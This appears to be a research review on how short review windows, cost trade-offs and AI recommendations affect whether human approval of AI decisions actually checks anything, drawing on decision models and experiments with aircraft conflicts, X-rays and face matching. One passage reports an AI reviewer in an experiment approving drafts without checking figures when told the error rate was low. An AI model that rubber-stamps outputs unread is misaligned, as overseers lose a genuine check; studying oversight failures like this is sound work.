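Suppose the bank's reviewer has time to check only whether the payee is new, and that 60% of frauds and 20% of legitimate payments go to new payees. A new payee then triples the odds of fraud, but rejection still isn't worthwhile. In a thousand payments, 20 of them fraudulent, rejecting every payment to a new payee would stop 12 frauds but also block 196 legitimate payments. Stopping one fraud is worth 10 needless rejections, so stopping 12 justifies only 120. The reviewer should therefore approve every payment, which means the approvals carry no information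 even though the reviewer looks at each case and weighs the evidence correctly.

If the reviewer has time to check for a second, independent warning sign that is equally strong, finding both signs raises the odds of fraud ninefold, which is enough to justify a rejection. Rejecting only payments with both signs catches 36% of frauds and stops 4% of legitimate payments. In this example, approvals begin to carry information once the reviewer has time to check for the second sign.

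Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to order a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states that a test makes sense only if its result could change the decision. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the resulting thresholds, which Pauker and colleagues proposed in 1980. The doctor neither tests nor treats below one probability of disease, and treats without testing above a higher one. Similarly, a reviewer would approve AI decisions unread below one error rate and reject them unread above a higher one. If no useful review is possible, the bank should switch from approving everything to rejecting everything when the AI error rate passes 9.1%, or 1 in 11.

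With normally distributed evidence, as in the table, even a poor reviewer occasionally sees something damning, so the best rule never approves everything. But reading also takes staff time. Suppose a needless rejection wastes ten minutes of staff time and a missed fraud wastes a hundred. At a d-prime of 0.5, review saves less than a tenth of a second per payment and takes 1.3 seconds. At a d-prime of 1, it saves 5.8 seconds and takes 2. Review starts to save more time than it takes at a window of about 1.6 seconds. If the stakes were a tenth as high, with a needless rejection wasting one minute and a missed fraud ten, review would not save time overall at any window, even with equally clear cases, and approving everything would use the least staff time.

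Several models of scarce attention reach this result in other ways. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that can miss an error but never raises a false alarm. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo if missed, checking stops being worthwhile when the AI error rate falls below 0.85%. At an error rate of 2%, the best checking time is about 4.3 minutes.

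Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, add a queue. In their model, the reviewer forms a first impression of each draft's risk and passes it unread if the risk is below

cost of reviewer time / (verification skill × cost of an escaped error)

Verification skill is the rate at which review removes the remaining risk. In a busy queue, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a draft must be riskier to justify a review. In one worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts lengthened the queue and raised the risk threshold for checking a draft from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore stopped checking some drafts of intermediate risk just as risky drafts became more common, even though the model included no cognitive bias. The parameters are illustrative, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

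*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses a theory called rational inattention, in which each unit of uncertainty a person removes takes mental effort. If approving is right 98% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the paper's formula implies that the person stops looking once the effort of gaining one bit of information outweighs about 18% of the value of a correct decision. But a short review window does not always lead a rational reviewer to put in less effort. Boyacı and colleagues also find that accurate machine input can make people think harder, and that this happens when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure. Presumably the machine's input can make the right decision uncertain enough that a case becomes worth checking when it otherwise would not have been.

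Lijo tested the prediction about error rates on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked nine figures in short financial briefs written by another model. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours of lost time, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told that the error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. When told that it was 10% or higher, the reviewer checked every figure. The experiment shows that weighing these times can be enough to make a reviewer approve drafts without checking them, but it isn't direct evidence about people, and the reviewer was given the times in its instructions.

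The same experiment showed that the policy depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The bank's reviewer would have the same weakness. At a d-prime of 2, a reviewer who believes that the AI is wrong in 0.2% of cases instead of 2% would catch 17% of frauds instead of 58%.

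A reviewer who approves everything also stops learning whether the AI's error rate has changed. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. An organisation can reasonably decide to approve drafts unread, but to keep doing so it needs evidence about the error rate from another source.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions, even if the job is officially described as review. This is true even when approving everything is a rational response to a short window, and the organisation cannot count those approvals as a second check. The paper recommends that when the window is shorter than a competent reviewer needs, the machine should act within preset limits instead of sending its actions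 to an approval queue, which at least makes it clear that nobody is checking individual cases.

### Changing the costs

The payment reviewer's low catch rate at a d-prime of 1 is partly a choice. If a missed fraud cost 49 times as much as a needless rejection, β would be 1, and the same reviewer would catch 69% of frauds using the same evidence. An approval would then lower the probability of error to 0.9%, the same as an approval from the table's reviewer with a d-prime of 2. But the reviewer would also reject 31% of right recommendations. In every thousand payments, that would mean stopping 14 frauds and rejecting about 302 legitimate payments.

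A low catch rate in a test with planted errors does not prove that reviewers cannot see the errors. They may see faint signs of trouble and judge, correctly or not, that the signs are too weak to act on. A tester can check for this by raising the penalty for a missed error. Reviewers will then catch more errors and also make more false rejections, but the catch rate will rise more if they have some sensitivity to the errors, whereas the two rates will rise equally if they have none.

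An organisation might instead set a fixed false rejection rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models detection this way, and notes that without a limit on false rejections or a penalty for them, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. If the bank tells its reviewers to accept a false rejection rate of 5%, a reviewer with a d-prime of 0.5 will catch 13% of frauds instead of 0.2%. The approvals become more informative, but the bank is worse off. Per thousand payments, the extra rejections stop fewer than three frauds, which is enough to justify about 25 needless rejections, but 49 of them are needless.

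The catch rate also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. Douer and Meyer point out that a system's designers and its operators may value the outcomes differently. If customers bear half the loss from each fraud and the reviewer counts only the bank's half, β doubles to 9.8 and, at a d-prime of 2, the catch rate falls from 58% to 44%. An approval policy can be rational for the reviewer or the company and still be bad for the people the errors harm. At Cigna, for example, the patient had to pay or appeal when a doctor signed a wrong denial.

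### Why no single cut-off in seconds exists

If the test for an informative approval is taken literally, an approval becomes informative after very little review time. In the diffusion model, a reviewer with any drift rate above zero starts to gain sensitivity as soon as non-decision time ends, which takes 1 second in the payment example. An approval after 1.3 seconds is therefore technically informative, although it leaves the probability of error at 2.0%.

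A more useful cut-off needs a standard, such as requiring an approval to at least halve the probability of error. The AI error rate, the costs and the optimal rule determine the sensitivity (d-prime) a reviewer needs to meet that standard. The reviewer's drift rate and the variation between cases determine how long it takes to gather enough evidence to reach that sensitivity. Adding non-decision time gives the shortest acceptable window. For the payment reviewer, halving the error probability from 2% to 1% takes a d-prime of about 1.84. The table shows how the window depends on the assumptions. Each row changes one assumption, except the last, which changes two.

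| Change to the payment example | Shortest window in which an approval halves the probability of error |
|---|---|
| None (equally clear cases) | 4.4 s |
| A missed fraud costs 49 times as much as a needless rejection, instead of 10 times | 1.8 s |
| Non-decision time is 3 s instead of 1 s | 6.4 s |
| The AI error rate is 0.2% instead of 2% | 8.8 s |
| The reviewer gathers evidence half as fast | 14.6 s |
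| Cases vary in clarity | 23.5 s |
| Cases vary in clarity and the reviewer gathers evidence half as fast | no window is long enough |

The 1.8-second window is short because the reviewer rejects a third of all legitimate payments. The 8.8-second window is for a better AI system. When errors are rarer, the reviewer needs stronger evidence before rejecting anything, so improving the AI can lengthen the time needed for a meaningful approval. The last row reflects a limit on the reviewer's ability, which changing the deadline would not remove.

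According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best reviewer of an AI system uses a different cut-off depending on what the system recommends. Suppose the bank's system also recommends blocking some payments, and 40% of those recommendations are wrong. Overruling a correct block releases a fraud, which costs ten times as much as leaving a legitimate payment blocked. β is then (60/40) × 10, or 15, compared with 4.9 for recommendations to release. The reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence to overrule a block than a release, even though the system is wrong about blocks twenty times as often.

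No published study appears to estimate how short review time can get before approvals stop carrying information, so the windows above are only illustrations based on invented values. Douer and Meyer leave decision time out of their model and suggest it as a topic for future work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires a window longer than a competent reviewer needs, but doesn't give a length in seconds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists the time reviewers take to approve as part of the evidence that an approval step works, but doesn't set a minimum either.

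The nearest figures come from narrower tasks. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers with no time limit took no more than 3.5 seconds on average to decide whether to follow an automated car's suggestion. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people labelled a game-playing agent's actions as they happened, and most estimated that they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or more per action to label them all correctly. To find a cut-off, an experimenter would have to vary the review window and measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate at each length.

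## How does the AI's recommendation change the reviewer's own judgement?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers gather evidence only from the case. They include the AI's recommendation only through the odds that it is right, which a well-informed reviewer can use to start out leaning towards "approve". In practice, a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation, "release", on the same screen as the payment details, and it may change how they weigh those details. To the extent that it does, a reviewer who approves is repeating the recommendation instead of checking it.

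### Four ways for advice to enter the race

In the race model, separate totals of evidence for "approve" and "reject" climb towards a threshold. A recommendation can affect the race in four ways. It can speed up the total for the recommended answer (*excitation*), slow down the total for the opposite answer (*inhibition*), give the recommended answer a head start, or lead the reviewer to change how much evidence they require before giving either answer.

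Suppose both totals start at 0 and the threshold is 90. For a legitimate payment, "approve" rises by 30 per second and "reject" by 20; for a fraudulent one, these rates are reversed. The AI system recommends releasing both payments. The table shows how each effect changes the reviewer's answers, using invented effect sizes.

| Effect of the recommendation to release | Time to approve the legitimate payment | Time to reject the fraud | Lead of "reject" over "approve" on the fraud |
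|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Excitation ("approve" rises by 6 per second more) | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Inhibition ("reject" rises by 6 per second less) | 3.0 s | 3.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Head start of 18 for "approve" | 2.4 s | 3.0 s | 0.6 s |
| Threshold of 105 for both answers | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 1.75 s |

The reviewer catches this fraud every time, but speeds and starting levels vary from case to case, so "approve" will win on more frauds when the lead of "reject" is shorter. Excitation, inhibition and a head start therefore all lower the catch rate. They also lower the false rejection rate, because they increase the lead of "approve" on legitimate payments. A higher threshold makes the reviewer slower but more accurate on both kinds of payment.

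Response times help distinguish the effects. Excitation and a head start make people agree with the AI faster than they would have reached the same answer unaided. Inhibition doesn't change how quickly people agree, but it makes them slower to overrule wrong advice.

Only some of these effects allow a reviewer to approve without looking at the case. If the recommendation alone raised the "approve" total by 45 per second, the total would reach the threshold of 90 in 2 seconds, even with the payment details hidden. A head start of 90 or an "approve" threshold of zero would trigger approval immediately, because only the distance between start and threshold matters. Inhibition cannot trigger an approval by itself, because slowing "reject" does not raise "approve".

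That safeguard is weaker than it may seem, because most frauds have some ordinary features. These features raise the "approve" total by 20 per second even on the fraud in the example. If inhibition stopped the "reject" total from rising at all, the reviewer would look at every payment for several seconds and then approve it, even if it was fraudulent.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues measured these effects in a simulated air traffic control task (*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, 2021). Their 24 participants, recruited from psychology students and a university's community pool, each made 2,400 decisions over two days. For each decision, they had 8 seconds to judge whether two aircraft on a display would come too close to each other. In half of the trials, a label beside each aircraft gave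 an automated aid's advice, "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF". In the other half, a meaningless string of symbols appeared instead.

The aid was right 90% of the time, about as often as the participants were without it. For each case with wrong advice, participants also judged a matching pair of aircraft unaided. Comparing their answers in the two cases shows how the wrong advice changed their judgement.

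| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 89% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 89% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct answer when the advice was right | 2.03 s | 2.08 s |
| Average time for a correct answer when the advice was wrong | 2.02 s | 2.48 s |

Right advice made participants more accurate but no faster. Overruling wrong advice took them almost half a second longer than reaching the same answer unaided. Inhibition would produce this pattern, and the race model fitted to the data supported that explanation. The fit showed some excitation, but inhibition was much stronger and explained most of the gain from right advice and most of the loss from wrong advice. Thresholds hardly changed. Strickland and colleagues also tested whether participants took in the advice first and used it as a head start, and found no support for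 this.

Agreeing with the aid amounts to approving its recommendation, so participants had a catch rate of 73% and a false rejection rate of 6%. Overall, 10% of the recommendations were wrong, compared with about 3% of those participants accepted (0.027/0.873), so their approval was evidence that a recommendation was correct.

However, the participants would have been a stricter check if they had not seen the advice. If they had judged every pair of aircraft unaided, with 89% accuracy, and approved the aid's recommendation only when it matched their own answer, they would have caught 89% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 11% of the correct ones. Only about 1.4% of the recommendations they approved would have been wrong.

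| Per 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants see the advice | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| Participants judge unaided | 11 | 99 | 110 |

Seeing the advice reduced total errors by about a quarter but more than doubled the number of the aid's errors that reviewers missed. On these figures, an organisation that wants the most accurate decisions overall should show its reviewers the advice, but one that employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's mistakes may do better to hide the advice at first.

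Participants in the experiment earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for wrongly rejecting the AI's advice, and lost nine for wrongly accepting it. Under this scoring, participants who saw the advice earned about 62 points per hundred decisions, but would have earned about 69 by ignoring it. They relied on the advice too much, although they knew only that wrongly accepting it would lose them substantially more points, not how many.

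The participants who gained the most accuracy from right advice also tended to lose the most from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). This makes it harder to select or train reviewers who benefit from right advice without being misled by wrong advice. Practice may help a little, since wrong advice reduced accuracy less on the second day, though the reduction was still substantial.

The experiment's conditions were easier than those of most real reviews. Participants saw immediately when they had made an error and, after each block, how often they had wrongly agreed with the aid. The aid failed once in every ten trials, so they saw its mistakes often. The cases were also clear-cut. Aircraft passing within 5 nautical miles of each other counted as a conflict, and every pair either came within 1.5 miles or stayed at least 8.5 apart. The bank's reviewer sees one fraud in fifty payments and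 may never learn about the ones they approved, so a catch rate of 73% could easily be too optimistic for that job.

People are sometimes faster to disagree with advice than to agree with it. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (2025), people on hard trials were about a quarter of a second faster to agree than to disagree when the advice was correct, but about a tenth of a second faster to disagree when it was incorrect. This fits with inhibition, which makes people slower to overrule advice than to give the same answer without it, but not necessarily slower than they would be to agree. In the payment example, inhibition delays the rejection of the fraud from 3.0 to 3.75 seconds, while a mistaken approval would take 4.5 seconds. Logs of approval and rejection times alone therefore can't show how much the advice slowed reviewers. Measuring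 that requires comparing them with times for similar cases reviewed without advice.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Inhibition was the main effect when the aid was about as accurate as the participants. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of task with aids that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. Participants treated the 75% reliable aid mainly as an adviser. With the 95% reliable aid, they accumulated evidence directly from its advice, as if the label were another fact about the aircraft. They also trusted the more reliable aid more, and it had larger effects on their choices and response times. Participants who reported more trust relied more on direct accumulation.

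In a later guide to this kind of modelling, Strickland and colleagues write that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation once it is more reliable. Organisations most want to deploy AI systems that outperform their staff. With these systems, the recommendation itself is likely to make up a growing part of the evidence behind an approval. If excitation is strong enough, a reviewer could approve without taking in anything about the case.

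Relying more on a better AI system can be reasonable, because the best rule for rejecting recommendations requires stronger evidence when errors are rarer. Suppose the participants in the 2021 experiment kept the same sensitivity (a d-prime of about 2.2) and the same implied view of how bad each kind of mistake is, and adjusted only to the aid's reliability.

| Reliability of the AI | Catch rate | Errors before review, per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors approved |
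|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (measured) | 73% | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| 95% (calculated) | 61% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 99% (calculated) | 31% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

As the AI improves, fewer errors get through and the combined system becomes safer, but the reviewer contributes less to its safety. When the AI is 99% reliable, the reviewer would stop 3 errors in a thousand cases and miss more than twice as many.

People may not adjust this far. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal detection task and found that operators use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. With an aid, participants performed worse than they would have with an optimal strategy, which the paper treats as a sign that people tend to underuse such aids. This is consistent with the aircraft results, because people can rely on a good aid more than on a poor one and still rely on it less than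 would maximise accuracy. Underuse lowers overall accuracy, but it might keep the catch rate above the calculated figures.

The influence of advice also depends on what else the reviewer has to do. The guide reanalyses an aircraft experiment in which participants sometimes also had to watch for particular call signs. Excitation was weaker with this second task, perhaps because a quick answer based on the aid's label would have made them miss the call sign. The result is tentative because excitation was not clearly different from zero in either condition.

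### Is there a head start towards agreeing?

In the aircraft task, participants classified the aircraft, and their answer showed whether they agreed with the aid. Many human reviewers instead have to approve or reject the recommendation itself. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on this kind of response, with 46 participants each. The participants, who were not selected for medical training, saw X-rays of limbs, each with a line of advice above it, such as "AI: Fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In other blocks, the first experiment attributed the advice to other participants, and the second attributed it to trained radiologists.

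The advice was right in only 60% to 67% of cases, and participants could often tell whether it was right. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82% of right recommendations and 26% of wrong ones, so about 15% of the recommendations they agreed with were wrong, compared with about 35% of all recommendations. In the second, participants accepted wrong advice more often when it missed a fracture (22%) than when it reported one that wasn't there (10%). A reviewer can check a reported fracture by looking for it, but has to search the whole image to confirm that nothing is broken. If this difference holds elsewhere, reviewers will be worse at catching an AI's omissions than its false alarms.

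Participants took longer over advice from the AI than over advice from people, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues fitted the race model and attributed the delay to slightly higher thresholds for AI advice. The speeds at which evidence accumulated did not depend on who had supposedly given the advice. This suggests people were a little more cautious with the AI but weighed the X-ray in much the same way. The difference in thresholds was less consistent in the second experiment. Because every trial included advice, the experiments do not show whether people are more or less cautious when they have an AI recommendation than when they have none.

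According to the paper, participants' bias towards agreeing was 5 to 30 times larger than this extra caution. They seemed to need less evidence to agree than to disagree, which in the race model is equivalent to a head start for "agree". Some bias towards agreeing would be sensible, since the advice was right more often than not. If the estimate is correct, any distrust of AI advice matters much less for review than people's readiness to accept advice from any source.

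The detailed estimates give reason for doubt, though. Participants in the second experiment appeared to need 1.4 units less evidence to agree than to disagree when the AI's advice was wrong, and 1.4 units more when it was right. In the first experiment, the bias was large for wrong advice and close to zero for right advice. But a reviewer doesn't know whether the advice is right before examining the case, so a real head start should be the same for both. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, a review of such models in safety-critical work, Boag, Strickland and colleagues call it circular to let the amount of evidence someone requires depend on what the case turns out to be.

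Van Maanen and colleagues point out that thresholds are hard to estimate when accuracy is high, as it was with right advice. That could hide a bias but does not readily explain why the bias would reverse. Models that used the same thresholds for right and wrong advice fitted the data worse, so the advice had some effect that those simpler models did not capture. It may have changed how people processed the image, and this change may have wrongly appeared in the estimates as a change in threshold. The figure of 5 to 30 times is therefore weak evidence for a fixed head start.

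Experiments that give people a hint beforehand offer better support for a head start. Boag and colleagues describe a medical image task in which a cue indicated the correct diagnosis 65% of the time, and people shifted their bias towards the cued answer. The task comes from *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018), which tested pathology residents and faculty as well as novices on images of cells. When later work made one diagnosis more common than the other, both experts and novices became biased towards the common diagnosis, though the experts less so.

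The timing of the recommendation might explain why a head start appeared in the cue task but not in the aircraft task. A reviewer who reads the recommendation before opening the case has no other information yet and can lean towards "approve" straight away. When the two appear together, as they did in the aircraft task, the reviewer may weigh them together. No experiment described here compared the two arrangements directly.

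### What a shorter window should do

The aircraft experiment did not test short time limits. Participants had 8 seconds to answer but usually took about 2, and they ran out of time in only 0.17% of trials. We can still use the mechanisms to predict what a tighter limit would do, but the prediction depends on which mechanism is at work.

The table applies two of them to the diffusion model's payment reviewer, with the same values as before and cases that vary in clarity. In one column, the recommendation gives "approve" a head start of 0.5. In the other, it shifts the drift rate by 0.1 towards "approve". The diffusion model has a single running total, so excitation and inhibition both become a change in drift rate. The 0.5 and 0.1 are again invented.

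| Review window | Catch rate with no effect of advice | Catch rate with a head start | Catch rate with changed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 67% | 50% | 64% |
| 5 s | 76% | 70% | 71% |
| 10 s | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 60 s | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| No limit | 84% | 84% | 79% |

The head start lowers the reviewer's accuracy by 17 percentage points at 2 seconds and by almost nothing at a minute. A change in drift lowers it by only 3 points at 2 seconds but by 5 with no time limit, because the recommendation keeps distorting how the reviewer weighs the evidence for as long as they look. More time should therefore remove most of the effect of a head start, but not the effect of a change in drift. If inhibition is the main effect, as it was in the aircraft experiment, a reviewer with unlimited time would still catch fewer errors than one who had not seen the advice.

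The head start also has a benefit: at 2 seconds, it lowers the false rejection rate from 33% to 19%.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) makes a similar prediction based on *anchoring*. On this account, people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it as they think, but stop too early when time or mental effort is scarce. Stopping early can be a rational trade-off between time and accuracy, so it is hard to correct with warnings alone.

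Inhibition causes a different problem when review time is short, because overruling wrong advice takes longer. In the payment example, the reviewer still approves the legitimate payment in 3.0 seconds, but inhibition delays the rejection of the fraudulent one to 3.75 seconds. With a limit of 3.5 seconds, the reviewer would approve the legitimate payment in time but would not finish rejecting the fraudulent one, which would go out if payments proceed unless vetoed.

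A reviewer who notices the time running out can avoid this by giving whichever answer is ahead. After 3.5 seconds, the "reject" total is 84 and the "approve" total is 70, so the reviewer would still catch the fraud. The deadline most harms reviewers who wait until they are certain before contradicting the AI. Their caution may be reasonable if they have to justify every rejection but not every approval.

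People usually settle for less evidence when they are short of time. Boag and colleagues report that the evidence threshold fell in every study they reviewed that increased time pressure. Those studies used deadlines, a faster flow of cases or instructions to hurry. A lower threshold does more damage when the reviewer already leans towards approving, as in the first race example, where the reviewer approved a fraud.

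The same review contains indirect evidence that deadlines cut off slow answers. In one set of aircraft experiments, people who also had to remember a second task delayed their conflict decisions to leave time for it. Under tight deadlines, they failed to answer far more often as a result. Boag and colleagues expect that answers slowed by inhibition could also become too slow under high time pressure, and Strickland and colleagues give the same warning about imperfect decision aids.

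Time pressure may push reviewers further in the direction their incentives already favour, which is not necessarily approval. Air traffic controllers short of time become more inclined to classify aircraft as in conflict, according to Boag and colleagues, because a missed conflict is much worse than a false alarm. A controller under pressure might therefore reject more of an AI system's "no conflict" recommendations, whether or not they are correct. A bank reviewer whose manager complains about delayed payments would probably lean towards approval, and any organisation that punishes only delays encourages this.

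In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an early test of these predictions in AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not raise the rate of automation bias above its usual level of about 7%, but it seemed to make the bias more severe.

The predictions are also more reliable for reviews that last seconds than for reviews that last minutes. Boag and colleagues found that models with a single accumulation process fitted decisions well when the average decision time was 2 to 10 seconds. A longer review is more likely to consist of separate steps, such as opening a customer's history, comparing addresses and then deciding whether to phone the customer. The AI's recommendation could also affect which steps the reviewer takes, or whether they take any. The aircraft and X-ray tasks could not show this effect because everything the participants needed was on the screen.

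## What happens in experiments when the review window is shortened?

The most direct test of these predictions uses a task that passport officers perform, judging whether two photographs show the same person. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces each. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer "same" or "different" and rate how sure they were. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Participants knew the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

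| Viewing time | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain from advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |

Cutting the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered people's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points before they saw advice, but by only 2.2 points afterward. The figure before advice is calculated from the paper's averages over first and final answers. Advice improved accuracy significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. At every viewing time, people with advice were still much less accurate than the system alone. An earlier version of the experiment, with a different set of faces, showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues suspect that those faces were too easy for advice to help much.

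### Catching the system's mistakes

The system made only two errors at each viewing time. On those pairs, its advice reduced participants' accuracy, relative to its earlier level, by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The drops were larger at the two shorter times, but the difference was not significant, and two errors per viewing time are too few to show whether people with less time are easier to mislead.

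Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make people accept more of the system's errors. That conclusion concerns the extra harm done by the advice. Accuracy on the same pairs, averaged over first and final answers, still fell significantly as viewing time got shorter. People therefore probably caught fewer of the system's errors when they had less time to look, whether or not the advice also misled them more.

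Participants changed their answer in about 1,660 of 10,062 trials, and all but about ten of these changes were to the system's answer. They switched much less often when they had been sure of their own answer, but at a given level of confidence they followed wrong advice about as readily as right advice. People who had guessed switched to the system's answer in 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. Participants could check the advice only against their memory, because the faces were no longer visible by then.

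These counts and averages also give a rough estimate of how many of the system's errors participants caught. In the table, any answer that differs from the system's recommendation counts as a rejection.

| Per 1,000 pairs, 77 with a wrong recommendation | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the system | 0 | 0 | 923 |
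| Participants before advice | 34 | 304 | 653 |
| Participants after advice | 21 | 155 | 789 |

On this estimate, participants' final answers rejected about 27% of the system's wrong outputs and about 17% of its correct ones. Their agreement lowered the probability that the system was wrong only from 7.7% to about 6.8%, compared with a drop from 10% to about 3% in the aircraft experiment.

One reason for the difference is that people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. Another is how the errors were chosen. Hua and colleagues took a real recognition network that had classified every pair correctly and reversed its answer on six pairs it had rated close to borderline. People found these pairs hard too, and participants' first answers were right on about 44% of them, compared with 67% of the rest. If the same cases are difficult for an AI system and its reviewer, the reviewer's overall accuracy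 overstates the share of the system's errors that the reviewer will catch.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a similar weakness in other face-matching experiments. In every one, performance fell steeply whenever the AI was wrong. The paper adds that participants may agree with the AI too readily because mistakes in a laboratory have no consequences for them.

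### Does accuracy level off?

We can use the first answers in Hua and colleagues' experiment to compare two versions of the diffusion model. D-prime should grow with the square root of time if all cases are equally clear, but level off if clarity varies. Converted to d-prime, the first answers give about 0.65 at 2 seconds, 0.80 at 5 and 0.91 at 10. D-prime therefore rose by a factor of only 1.4 between 2 and 10 seconds, while the square-root rule predicts a factor of 2.2.

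| Viewing time | Measured accuracy before advice | Square-root rule, matched at 2 s | Levelling-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| 10 s | 67.6% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The levelling-off curve has a ceiling at a d-prime of about 1.04, or 70% accuracy. On this curve, extending viewing from 10 seconds to a full minute would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. Accuracy also fell faster as the window got shorter, which matches the model's prediction. It fell by about 0.4 points for each second removed between 10 and 5 seconds, and by about 0.9 points for each second removed between 5 and 2.

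This is a rough calculation from published averages, and Hua and colleagues did not fit such a model. It sets two parameters from three data points, so a good fit was likely, and other curves that flatten out would also fit. It assumes that people did not favour "same" or "different", and it ignores non-decision time. Allowing one second for non-decision time would make the square-root rule fit even worse, because evidence time would then grow ninefold instead of fivefold. The estimated ceiling would fall slightly, to about 69%.

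The flattening may also have occurred simply because participants with 10 seconds stopped looking once they had made up their minds. According to studies that Hua and colleagues review, people with no time limit usually match a pair of faces in 5 to 6 seconds. If participants did stop early, a reviewer who kept comparing the faces might do better.

In another experiment described in the same paper, accuracy was about 60% when faces appeared for 0.2 seconds and close to 90% at 2 seconds, about the same as with no limit. People reached their ceiling sooner, and it was much higher, presumably because the pairs were easier. So neither the 70% ceiling nor the time needed to approach it applies to face matching in general, let alone to other kinds of review.

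The curve is different when people search a cluttered image. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 people without screening experience look for a gun or a knife in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse so the researchers could record how much of it they searched.

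Sensitivity was 1.96 with 5 seconds and 2.81 with 10, a ratio of 1.43. This is close to the 1.41 that the square-root rule predicts when time doubles. The match may be a coincidence, because different people worked under the two limits and uncovering an image is not much like weighing a steady stream of evidence. Still, the results show that 5 to 10 seconds can be well short of the point where more time stops helping.

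The extra time matters even more when people have to look up the evidence. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment in which people answered clinical questions with three possible answers, first unaided and without a time limit, then with a tool for searching the medical literature. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points, to 65%, under low time pressure, but by only 10 points, to 41%, under high time pressure.

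### Does hurry make people rely on the AI?

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on it. Their greater dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was not.

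Time pressure can improve people's performance when they work with a highly reliable automated aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore such an aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed it and did at least as well as the aid. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might therefore correct people's tendency to rely too little on good automation.

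That may be a sensible way to improve target detection, but it is a bad way to verify the aid's output, because someone who always follows the aid catches none of its errors.

In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for letters in simulated medical images, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure lowered their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly. People with the aid still did worse than it would have done alone, however much time they had.

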